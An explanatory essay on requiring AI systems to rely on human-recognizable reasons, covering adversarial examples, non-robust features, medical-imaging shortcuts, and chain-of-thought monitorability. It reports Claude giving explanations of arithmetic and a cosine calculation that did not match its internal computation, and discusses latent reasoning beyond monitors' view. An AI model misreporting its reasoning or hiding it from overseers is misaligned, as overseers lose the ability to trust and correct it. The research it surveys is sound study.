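# Should AI Systems Be Required to Rely on Human-Recognizable Reasons?

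## What would the requirement demand?

Machine-learning systems often reach correct answers in ways that people do not use and sometimes cannot follow. Some researchers, lawyers and policy bodies want to limit these systems to recognizable reasons, at least in serious matters. A *recognizable reason* is one that an informed person can identify and see as relevant to the conclusion. *Alien reasoning* uses patterns, concepts or steps that people do not have or cannot follow, though it may be correct.

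Suppose a hospital has a program that reads chest scans and flags the ones that show early cancer. On several thousand scans with known outcomes, it makes fewer mistakes than the hospital's doctors. Engineers find that it relies on a faint texture in the lung tissue, a pattern in the brightness of neighbouring pixels that no doctor can see, even with the spot circled. Nobody can explain why the texture is associated with cancer. A doctor who followed the program would catch more tumours but could not give the patient a medical reason for the biopsy.

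### How a model comes to use a pattern

The engineers did not design the program to look for texture. The program is a *classifier*, a long calculation that uses millions of adjustable numbers to turn the pixels of a scan into a score. During training, engineers run it on scans with known diagnoses, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the numbers to bring the scores closer to the diagnoses. The calculation can end up using any property of the scan that lowers the error, whether or not doctors have a name for it. A *feature* is any property computed from an input that a model can use to make a prediction. Language models, which produce text one word at a time, learn in much the same way. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a report from Anthropic, the company that develops the model Claude, describes the strategies models learn in training as inscrutable even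 to their developers.

The texture might be a real sign of disease, or it might come from the scanner. Suppose the hospital sends its sickest patients to one older machine, which leaves a slight grain in the image. The grain then predicts cancer in this hospital's records but not elsewhere. A pattern that works in the training data but stops working when conditions change is called a *shortcut*. A *distribution shift* is any difference between a system's training data and the data it is used on, such as data from a new scanner, younger patients, or a hospital in another country.

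*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) draws a similar line among the predictive features that people find inscrutable. Some may be real but open only to "alien" perception, and others may be artifacts of the learning method, comparable to lens flares in a photograph. Awkwardly, artifacts can be useful for prediction too, so a good score on familiar data does not tell the hospital which of the two it has. (Some features have a further weakness: a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the image can reverse them. Researchers call these *non-robust features*.)

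### Four places where a requirement can apply

The requirement is ambiguous unless it specifies what must be recognizable. It could apply to the features a model takes from its input, the concepts it forms internally, the steps it writes out, or the justification that comes with its result. A system can meet the requirement for one of these but not another.

The scan program relies on features that doctors don't recognize. A requirement on features would limit the program to properties that doctors already look for, such as the size and outline of a nodule.

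Arithmetic shows how a model can have ordinary features but strange concepts. A language model that adds two numbers takes in digits and gives a familiar kind of answer. But in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark analyzed three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as a generalized helix, a sort of spiral. The researchers propose that the models add by manipulating the helices for the two numbers, using a "Clock" algorithm that differs from the way pupils learn to add.

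Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a language model can do only a limited amount of computing before it has to produce a word. To solve a hard problem, it writes down an intermediate result and uses that as input for the next step. These notes make up its *chain of thought*, the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. People can read the notes because they are mostly in plain language, and a requirement that applied to them would keep them readable. But readable notes may not describe what the model actually computed. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one inside the model.

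A result can be justified without an account of how the model found it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) takes as its starting point OpenAI's release, on 6 October 2026, of a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts with supporting proof material. A mathematician can check a proof line by line and accept the theorem while knowing nothing about how the model found it. A model that used alien concepts and wrote down none of its reasoning steps could therefore meet a requirement that covered only the justification. Medicine offers fewer justifications this strong. A scan doesn't prove a diagnosis, so the doctor has to trust either the program's track record or its reasons.

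An AI's reasons can be recognizable to people even if it doesn't reason as they do. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ask for something stronger, which is AI that reasons much as its users would and reports that reasoning truthfully. They observe that even readable models often fall short of this. Several research projects model people's choices as a weighted sum of considerations, but many of the people interviewed by researchers described rules with cut-offs. Suppose a model for allocating kidneys adds up points for a patient's age and time on the waiting list. Anyone can read the sum and see why each term counts, so the model's reasons are recognizable even if no doctor decides that way.

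### Relying on a reason and stating one

The hospital could easily supply recognizable justifications by adding a language model to its scan program. For each flagged scan, the model would write a short paragraph citing, for example, an irregular margin in the upper left lobe. The paragraph might accurately describe the scan, but the program would still be using the texture to decide which scans to flag.

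Anthropic's researchers found a real example of this gap when they traced what happens inside Claude as it adds 36 and 59. One path in the computation roughly estimates the sum, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1, which is valid but is not the method it used. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help, and so ended up with two unconnected skills.

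The mismatch does no harm in arithmetic, but it could in the hospital. A doctor who believes that the program looks at margins will go on trusting it after the hospital buys a new scanner, since the margins are as clear as ever on the new images. If the texture no longer shows up, the doctor's confidence rests on a reason that never affected the program's answers. A stated reason is *faithful* when it contributed to the answer in the way described.

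One way to test whether a system relies on a supposed reason is to change that reason inside the system and see whether the answer changes. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answered Austin, and Anthropic researchers found an internal step representing Texas on the way to that answer. When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is much better evidence of reliance than anything the model might write about itself. But by Anthropic's own account in 2025, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and a person needed several hours to work through a few dozen words.

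Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should avoid the problem by designing models that are interpretable from the start. She thinks explaining an opaque model after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice. If the hospital's program were a short scoring rule, the doctor could see what the program relies on by reading the rule itself.

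### Three kinds of alien reasoning

Reasoning can be alien because it uses a concept that people lack but could learn. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with Russian, which requires speakers to distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*). English uses one word for both, but English speakers can learn the distinction. The paper also cites work on scientific ideas that existing research communities would be unlikely to come up with but could understand and test once someone proposed them. The lung texture may be like this, and a display that exaggerated it might teach doctors to see it.

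Pierucci and colleagues are mainly interested in a problem that is harder to fix, an internal distinction for which no adequate human concept exists. Researchers might locate such a distinction in a model, measure when it is active and change it to alter the model's behaviour, without being able to say what it represents. Part of the paper's case is mathematical. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, while an idealized, infinite space of internal states has a strictly larger infinity of possible properties, so most of those properties have no description. The argument is sound but limited, because it concerns every possible property and training selects very few. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models use any properties that people cannot grasp is an empirical question.

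Other reasoning contains only familiar steps but is too long to follow. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines a form of opacity that applies here, in which the responsible person cannot survey the steps from a known input to a known, desirable output in time. Opacity in this sense depends on who is reading and how long they have. An argument of a million elementary steps is opaque to a doctor with ten minutes, but perhaps not to a team with a year or to a second program that checks each step.

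Models can also reason without writing anything down. This *latent reasoning* takes place in a model's internal numbers, and researchers often call it "neuralese" when people cannot reliably understand or monitor it. Latent reasoning became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026, when the news outlet *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a technique that allows more computing before the model has to write anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, a model from 2023. Hashim takes this to suggest that Astra must still write out much of its reasoning.

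Reasoning that a model leaves unwritten may still be ordinary. Claude never wrote down the step from Dallas to Texas, but anyone would accept it. Readers only lack access to such a step, and a tool that exposes the model's internals could provide it. That tool would not help a doctor follow an argument a million steps long.

### How strong a demand, and for what purpose

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a document on AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states such a demand. Its companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as produce text, includes legibility among ten principles. Under this principle, developers and users should be able to represent an agent's decision-making, including its intermediate reasoning steps, "in terms accessible to deployers, operators, users, and affected external parties". In everyday use, a text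 is *legible* when a given reader, human or machine, can follow and check it. The principle extends this idea to a whole decision-making process, but it applies mainly to written steps and justifications. It does not rule out the use of a feature that no doctor can see, provided somebody can give an accessible account of how the system used it.

The strictest version of the requirement is a ban, as in *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), which says that "Advances in AI capabilities cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability." Hashim reports that some safety researchers hold a similar view, that developers should never give up monitorability for performance. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its written reasoning and other evidence. A preference for monitorability is weaker than a ban. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak,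 Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, which leaves them free to conclude that some gain is worth the loss. A duty to disclose is weaker still. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also asked developers to report on monitorability.

A ban would require the hospital to switch the program off. A preference would require it to choose another program that uses visible signs, if one exists and does about as well. A duty to disclose would let the hospital keep the program but require it to tell doctors and patients that the program depends on a texture nobody can explain.

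Some evidence suggests that the public shares this preference. Keswani and colleagues described three imaginary systems to 150 online participants in the United States. The first could not accurately report how it reached its output. The second reported accurately on a process that felt foreign, and the third reported accurately on a process designed to mirror how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem. Participants were told that all three were equally accurate, and 86.6 percent could imagine situations in which they would prefer the system with human-like reasoning. A statistically significant majority preferred it in 5 of 16 areas of use, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting, while for weather forecasts many participants had no preference. Because the survey assumed equal accuracy, it supports recognizable reasoning only as a tie-breaker, and the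 hospital cannot use it to determine how many missed tumours people would accept in exchange for such reasoning. When asked in more detail about kidney allocation and self-driving cars, most participants rated accuracy as essential.

The purpose of the requirement determines how strong it should be and where it should apply. Korbak and colleagues want to catch misbehaviour by reading chains of thought for signs of intent. For that, the written steps must match what the model is doing, and a justification composed afterwards is of little use. Someone worried about reliability in new conditions cares most about features, because the program will fail on a new scanner if the texture disappears, however good its explanation is. Justice to those affected depends on the justification. A patient, or a defendant denied bail, needs a reason she can understand and dispute, and disputing a reason the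 system did not rely on would not help her.

People may also want understanding for its own sake. Zhu and colleagues list four grounds for valuing human understanding: it helps people work out what to pursue, act effectively, govern collective choices, and satisfy curiosity. Because only some of this depends on catching errors, they argue that understanding keeps its value even where an AI system produces and checks results more reliably than a person could. Understanding for its own sake need not include how the program works. A biological account of the texture would satisfy a pathologist curious about the disease, even if the program had made no use of that account. This understanding can also come after the result is in use. One of the designs that Zhu and colleagues propose runs a learning workflow alongside the productive one, on its own schedule and budget. The hospital could go on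 flagging tumours while its pathologists study the tissue to learn what the texture is.

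## Do patterns that people cannot see really predict?

A hospital has reason to keep a program that relies on an invisible texture only if the texture carries information about cancer. For some years most researchers doubted that such patterns carried any information, because of *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. In the best-known case, an invisible change to the pixels in a photograph of a panda made a classifier 99.3 percent confident that it showed a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* recounts that researchers at first assumed the models had fitted noise in their training data.

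*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that models are easy to fool because they have learned patterns that really do predict the answer, and a tiny change to the image can make those patterns point to the wrong one. Critics have since narrowed this claim a good deal but have not overturned it.

### Useful, robust and non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two possible answers, which they write as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f takes an image x and returns a number, rescaled so that over all the data it has a mean of zero and a variance of one. A feature is *useful* if its number tends to have the same sign as the answer:

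E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E is the average over the data. If a measure of texture is mostly positive on scans with cancer (y = +1) and mostly negative on scans without it (y = −1), the product of the measure and y is positive on average. A higher average means the feature is more useful.

A feature is *robustly useful* if it remains useful when an opponent may tamper with every image:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

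Here δ is a change to the image, and the minimum is over all permitted changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a set amount. The opponent picks the most damaging change for each image separately. A *useful non-robust feature*, the kind that a tiny, deliberately chosen change can reverse, meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

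Human perception enters the two formulas only through the list of permitted changes, which researchers restrict to alterations too small to matter to the eye. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as brittle and therefore incomprehensible to humans, but a feature can have one property without the other. A radiologist may see a faint hairline fracture that a small change to the pixels would erase, and a texture that no radiologist can see might survive every permitted change. So the experiments on non-robust features concern only one kind of pattern that people cannot see, and the hospital's texture may or may not be of that kind.

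Ordinary training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, since it rewards whatever predicts.

### A hundred faint clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already used a simple probability argument to show why a model might rely on brittle patterns even when a sturdy one is available.

Suppose a program has 101 clues to whether a scan shows cancer. One is visible, such as the outline of a nodule. Its value is +1 for cancer or −1 for no cancer, and it is correct 90 percent of the time. The other hundred are faint. Each has a mean of +0.2 when there is cancer and −0.2 when there is none, with a standard deviation of 1, and varies independently of the other clues.

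One faint clue helps little, because it points the right way only 58 percent of the time, which is the chance that a normally distributed number with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1 is above zero. Averaging all hundred clues leaves the mean at 0.2 but divides the standard deviation by the square root of 100, to 0.1. The average is right 97.7 percent of the time, because its mean is two standard deviations above zero. A classifier can average a hundred barely perceptible cues by simple addition, which no radiologist can do in her head.

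Now an opponent shifts every faint clue by 0.4 in the wrong direction. That is less than half of a clue's usual variation, so no single clue looks odd. But the mean of the average moves from 0.2 to −0.2, which is two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the average's accuracy drops to 2.3 percent. The same shift cannot change the sign of the visible clue, which is still right 90 percent of the time.

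Even the best possible weighting of all 101 clues is right on 98.8 percent of ordinary scans but only 6.7 percent after the shift. Tsipras and colleagues proved a general limit for cases like this. If the visible clue is right with probability p, a classifier with an error rate of e on ordinary scans can be right under attack at most e × p/(1 − p) of the time. When p is 0.9, the limit is nine times the error rate, so a classifier that errs on 2.3 percent of ordinary scans can be right at most about 20 percent of the time under attack. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the clues themselves.

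In this example every faint clue is real evidence, and the pattern is the most accurate one available and also the easiest to reverse. So fragility does not prove that a model has learned noise. But the example assumes that the faint clues exist. Tsipras and colleagues looked for them in a standard set of handwritten digits. They found that an ordinary classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated features, while a classifier trained to resist attack ignored features correlated below a certain level. They also noted that, with a limited number of images, weights on weak features can arise from noise.

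### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether faint patterns really predict an image's class by building a training set in which the visible evidence could not help. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish.

The researchers first trained an ordinary classifier. For each training photograph, they then chose a target class, computed a tiny change that made the classifier assign the photograph to that class, and relabeled the photograph to match. For example, they labeled a photograph "cat" if the change made the classifier see a cat, even though people would still clearly see a dog. A person looking through the altered collection would have said the labels were wrong. The researchers trained a new model from scratch on this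 collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

In one version, they gave each photograph a random target. In the other, they gave every photograph in a class the same wrong target, such as "cat" for all photographs of dogs.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
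| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 percent on the first collection and 11 percent on the second. Models trained almost entirely on mislabelled pictures could sort real ones, even though only a change nobody could see linked the training pictures to their labels.

The fixed-target scores are lower, but they are the stronger evidence. With random targets, visible features are roughly useless because dogs appear under every label. With fixed targets, they are misleading, because a model that learned what dogs look like would learn to call them cats and would get every real dog in the test wrong. The model scored 43.7 percent because, on that share of the test photographs, the faint features pointed to the correct label and outweighed the visible ones.

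Later repeats support the finding, though the scores vary. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got 62.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4 percent with fixed ones. The fixed-target score is still about three times what guessing would achieve, but it is ten points below the original result. The strength of the effect evidently depends on the model and on how researchers compute the changes.

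### Leaks and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the procedure had put some visible evidence back into the photographs. To turn a dog into a "cat", the procedure slightly changes the pixels in whatever direction makes the classifier more likely to label the photograph a cat, and this may add a faint trace of an ordinary, robust cat feature. A new model could learn from that trace over thousands of photographs.

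Goh built ten features that were provably robust and trained a simple classifier on those alone. With random targets, it scored 23.5 percent on the CIFAR-10 test, well above the 10 percent expected from guessing. (Goh compares this with a total of 88 percent, but that is the Restricted ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3 percent.) Robust features can therefore account for a good part of the random-target result, possibly more than Goh measured, since the ten features were very simple. With fixed targets, the same classifier scored 6.81 percent, worse than guessing, as expected if robust features point to the wrong class. Goh concluded that the fixed-target result was better supported. In a response published with the comment, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that leakage was possible and said it was one of their main reasons for designing the fixed-target set.

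In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) disputed the title of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. Their procedure finds changes that fool one classifier and often fool others trained on the same task, as one would expect if the changes altered something real in the picture. Nakkiran searched for changes that would fool one classifier while ten others, trained from different random starting points, kept giving the right answer, and found many. These changes fooled the target classifier about 99 percent of the time but fooled a newly trained one in only 0.8 or 1.7 percent of cases, depending on how the experiment limited their size. The rates for changes found by the usual procedure were 52.1 and 82.5 percent, respectively.

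Nakkiran then reran the relabelling experiment with these changes and fixed targets. The new models scored 2.5 and 2.8 percent on real photographs. They had learned the visible features and applied the wrong labels to them, because the invisible changes contained nothing to learn. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit only flaws in one particular model, and the fact that a model is easy to fool is not by itself evidence that it has discovered anything.

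Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature one can write down a brittle one that gives the same number on every real image, so every collection of data "has" non-robust features by definition. Ilyas and colleagues had conceded something similar in their paper, where they say that the formulas admit contrived cases which their experiments exclude: a model trained on a contrived feature of that sort would fail on real photographs, and theirs did not.­

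The case for predictive patterns therefore rests more on the relabelling experiment than on the formulas. Crawford and colleagues have since sorted adversarial examples into two kinds. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points and checked whether a change that fooled the original also affected the copies' outputs. If it did, they took the change to have altered a feature of the data, and if it hardly affected them, they called it a bug. With the weakest attack they tried, 64 percent of the successful examples were bugs, compared with only 0.2 percent for an attack eight times as strong. After random crops, flips and small rotations, about 86 percent of the bug images went back to their correct label, while 95 percent of the ordinary adversarial images kept the false one.

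### The net gain on ordinary photographs

Patterns that people cannot see can also mislead a model when nobody is attacking it. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs to compare a standard classifier with one trained to resist attack, which relies less on brittle patterns. Both models were right on 66.1 percent of the photographs and both were wrong on 19.6 percent. Only the standard model was right on 10.0 percent, and only the resistant model was right on 4.3 percent. If brittle patterns explain the difference between the models, the errors they caused offset nearly half of their benefit, leaving a net gain of 5.7 percentage points.

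Zhang and colleagues blurred the photographs to check that fine detail was responsible. Blurring cut the standard model's accuracy from 100 to 23.7 percent on photographs that only it had got right. A milder blur raised its accuracy from zero to 31.8 percent on photographs that only the resistant model had got right. Some of that gain was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen photographs the standard model got wrong, so its accuracy could only rise. In a further test, whose result is harder to explain away, they moved the fine detail of a misleading photograph onto a different one, and the wrong label came with it in only 0.17 percent of cases. The detail misleads only in combination with its original picture, so nobody could compile a list of bad textures and delete them.

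### Fragments of familiar things

A pattern that people cannot see may still be part of something they recognize. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of recognizable things, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to statistical quirks of the dataset that have nothing to do with dogs or cats.

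They tested this by training models on relabelled photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and testing them on reconstructed photographs that kept only the features used by an attack-resistant classifier. If the invisible patterns were separate from the visible ones, the models should have done no better than guessing. With fixed targets, the models scored 11 to 14 percent on CIFAR-10, barely above guessing, and 22 to 24 percent on a nine-class version of ImageNet, about twice the score from guessing. Springer and colleagues treat these as lower bounds, because visible features pull such models towards wrong answers. The results establish that some overlap exists, but they are too small to show that most invisible patterns are fragments of familiar ones.

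Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reach a related conclusion by looking inside the model. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the overlap does little harm. But an opponent can activate many features slightly, and the small amounts of interference add up to a large false signal, much as the shifts to the hundred faint clues did. On this account, an adversarial change looks like noise because it touches many unrelated features that happen to share space with the target.

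In small artificial networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made a network easier to fool, and that training it to resist attack reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second finding, and only with an indirect measure. They also suggest that a new model can learn from the changes made in the relabelling experiment because those changes encode mixtures of useful circuits, though they have not tested this directly. If they are right, some of the patterns that look alien to people are ordinary features stored in compressed form, and better tools for interpreting models might separate them.

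### Other ways of learning from the same pictures

Ilyas and colleagues extracted their patterns from models trained on labelled examples, and tested them on models trained the same way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined how useful the patterns were under other kinds of training. They used three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a simple classifier to what the model had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached on normal photographs.

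On CIFAR-10, non-robust features kept 0.307 of their normal usefulness and robust features kept 0.791. Each figure is the worst result among four methods (the three above and ordinary labelled training). On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the figures were 0.134 and 0.672. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training, and that a truly useful feature should work for many.

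That last step is a choice of definition, which a hospital need not accept. Its program learns from labelled scans, and if the texture predicts cancer in new patients, the doctor has little reason to care that a model trained to fill in missing patches would not have used it. But the result does count against the stronger idea that these patterns are plain facts about the pictures that any capable learner would pick up.

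Ilyas and colleagues had reported that a model trained in the ordinary way would resist attack if its training photographs contained only robust features. Li and colleagues attacked such models with a stronger method and found accuracies between 0.23 and 3.52 percent for three of the training methods. They infer that the supposedly robust features are not robust across training methods either, and they doubt that anyone has extracted truly robust features from real photographs.

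Crawford and colleagues reproduced the collapse but attributed it to the procedure. Under the same attack, a model trained directly to resist attack kept 61.6 percent accuracy, while a model trained in the ordinary way on the "robust" photographs kept 2.0 percent. The researchers found that the second model had gone back to brittle patterns, which the cleaned photographs still contained. The features a model uses depend on how it processes the pictures as well as on the pictures themselves. Cleaning the training scans would therefore not be enough to restrict a program to recognizable features. The restriction would have to apply to the training itself or to the form of the model.

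### Artifact or knowledge

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that even if a pattern predicts on new data, for models trained in several ways, this does not settle whether it tells us anything about the world. The riddle in the title is Nelson Goodman's. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet only "green" seems fit for predicting the next emerald. Goodman could find no better reason for this preference than habit. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped the habit, because our ancestors survived by noticing the similarities that mattered. A neural network has no such ancestry, and Buckner suggests that it may offer science a different starting point, with features that seem as unnatural to us as "grue" but predict well.

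Such features may still be artifacts, like lens flares. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where sunlight flickering between the trees reliably brought on a visual migraine, a jagged shimmering arc across the field of view. At that time, seeing the arc was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day. But the arc came from the way Buckner's brain processed the flickering light and was not part of the forest. A network's processing might produce similar artifacts.

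But a pattern is not necessarily an artifact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have a fourth kind of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. These contrasts affect how the birds choose mates, so a biologist who dismissed them as tricks of avian eyesight would fail to understand the display. Whether something counts as an artifact also depends on what the investigator wants to know. When engineers add smooth waves together to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots next to the jump. An investigator can use the overshoot to locate the jump, but would misjudge the jump's height by relying on it.

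Buckner proposes three approaches. Researchers could catalogue the kinds of inscrutable feature and trace which design choices produce each. They could *triangulate*, as sociologists do when no single method is trustworthy, and trust a pattern more if it turns up under many different methods. They could also intervene. If chemists could use a pattern in a protein to make it fold in a chosen way, the pattern would be hard to dismiss as an artifact. The comparison by Li and colleagues amounts to a triangulation, and the non-robust features of photographs did poorly in it. Intervention is a demanding standard for a medical scan, since altering the texture in the image does not treat the patient. Buckner allows that some sciences may have to settle for a pattern that holds up across many situations.

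### Race and sex in medical images

Two findings from medicine come closer to the hospital's problem, because the models predicted facts about patients that doctors could not read from the same images. Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a model on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. It could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result held on two separate sets of 12,026 and 999 patients. Eye doctors had not known that the retina differed visibly between the sexes. Maps of the image areas that most influenced the model's predictions highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula. These are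 most of the visible features in such a photograph, and the maps did not show how they differ between men and women.

Korot and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, also predicted sex with a different model and tested it on patients from a different source. The model was right for 85.4 percent of healthy eyes but only 69.4 percent of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision. This difference suggests that at least part of the cue lies at the fovea, and it is better evidence of the cue's location than the maps gave.

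*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) found that models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. The models' AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The researchers tried hard to find what the models were relying on. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the pattern of diseases with one of 0.61, so neither could explain the result. Covering parts of the image did not trace the signal to one region, and filtering did not trace it to one level of detail. Models still did well on images so degraded that the radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

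Success at several hospitals makes a quirk of one scanner unlikely, but it does not rule out differences in how staff take and process images of different patients. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings of this kind do affect what such models predict, and that the effect partly reflects biases in the original collections. Some of the signal may therefore come from the clinic and some from the body, and an AUC cannot separate them. (Models that learn to recognize a hospital in place of a disease are a related problem.)

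None of these studies tested whether the cue was non-robust in the technical sense. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this for other medical tasks by running the relabelling experiment on five collections, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT images. Models trained only on relabelled images reached 59 percent accuracy on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11, and 82 percent on X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50. These results are the most direct evidence that a program like the hospital's could benefit from patterns no doctor can see.

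The results from Mouton and colleagues are weaker than they look, for a reason Goh gave in 2019. The researchers chose their targets at random, so traces of visible features may have leaked into the training images, and they ran no fixed-target version that would exclude this. They also shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, far coarser than anything a radiologist would read. Suppressing the brittle patterns reduced accuracy on ordinary test images, which is consistent with the patterns carrying information. But when the researchers blurred the images, added noise or changed the contrast, models that used those patterns did worse on most of the collections than models trained to avoid them. The pneumonia X-rays were the exception, and a model trained only on relabelled images still performed well on them.

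## Do systems with recognizable reasons hold up better in new conditions?

Blur and noise are mild changes compared with a move to another hospital. There is a general argument that recognizable reasons should hold up better after such a move. Doctors know that a lung tumour often has a ragged outline because it grows into the tissue around it. This happens whichever hospital or scanner is used, so they have grounds to expect the outline to keep predicting cancer after a distribution shift. The texture in the hospital's scans is unexplained, so nobody can say which changes would remove it.

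The argument depends on two assumptions, that people are right about which causes are stable and that when a system uses a familiar feature, the feature predicts the outcome for the reason people have in mind. In medicine, both assumptions are sometimes wrong.

### Programs that learned the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on scans from a third, in Indiana. A model trained on scans from both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those systems, but only 0.815 on the Indiana scans.

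Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of scans from Mount Sinai but only 1.2 percent of scans from the NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai scan as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH scan would reach an AUC of 0.861, because about nine in ten of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the other scans came from the NIH. A classifier trained to identify the source from the image was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the scans from each hospital system.

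To check whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. When both halves had the same rate of pneumonia, the model did about as well in Indiana as in the two systems it was trained on. When the rates differed about tenfold, it did better in those two systems but not in Indiana.

The shortcut seems to have inflated the model's score on the hospital systems it was trained on more than it damaged the model. When tested within a single system, where knowing the hospital is little help, the combined model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its 0.815 in Indiana is similar to those scores and no worse than the 0.756 and 0.725 that models trained on one system alone scored there. These comparisons are rough because only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia. But a hospital that bought the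 program because of the 0.931 would have greatly overestimated how well it would perform.

Early programs for detecting COVID-19 had a more serious version of the problem. Developers often took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way, and the models lost half of their predictive performance on images from elsewhere. They relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body, because the style of the markers differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the models' predictions shifted to match. Moving the collarbones to the top of an image also raised the predicted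 odds of COVID-19, because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues tried two simpler models, a smaller network and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Neither narrowed the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar images. Some shortcuts, including the patients' positions, carried over to the second collection, so a test at another hospital can miss them. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should examine what a model relies on before anyone uses it on patients.

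Better data removes some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) searched several COVID-19 image collections for two of them, differences in sharpness and in contrast. It found both in a collection that computer scientists had assembled, but neither in three that medical professionals had curated. Models trained at a single centre still often exploit local quirks such as the type of scanner and do poorly elsewhere, according to *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a review from April 2026.

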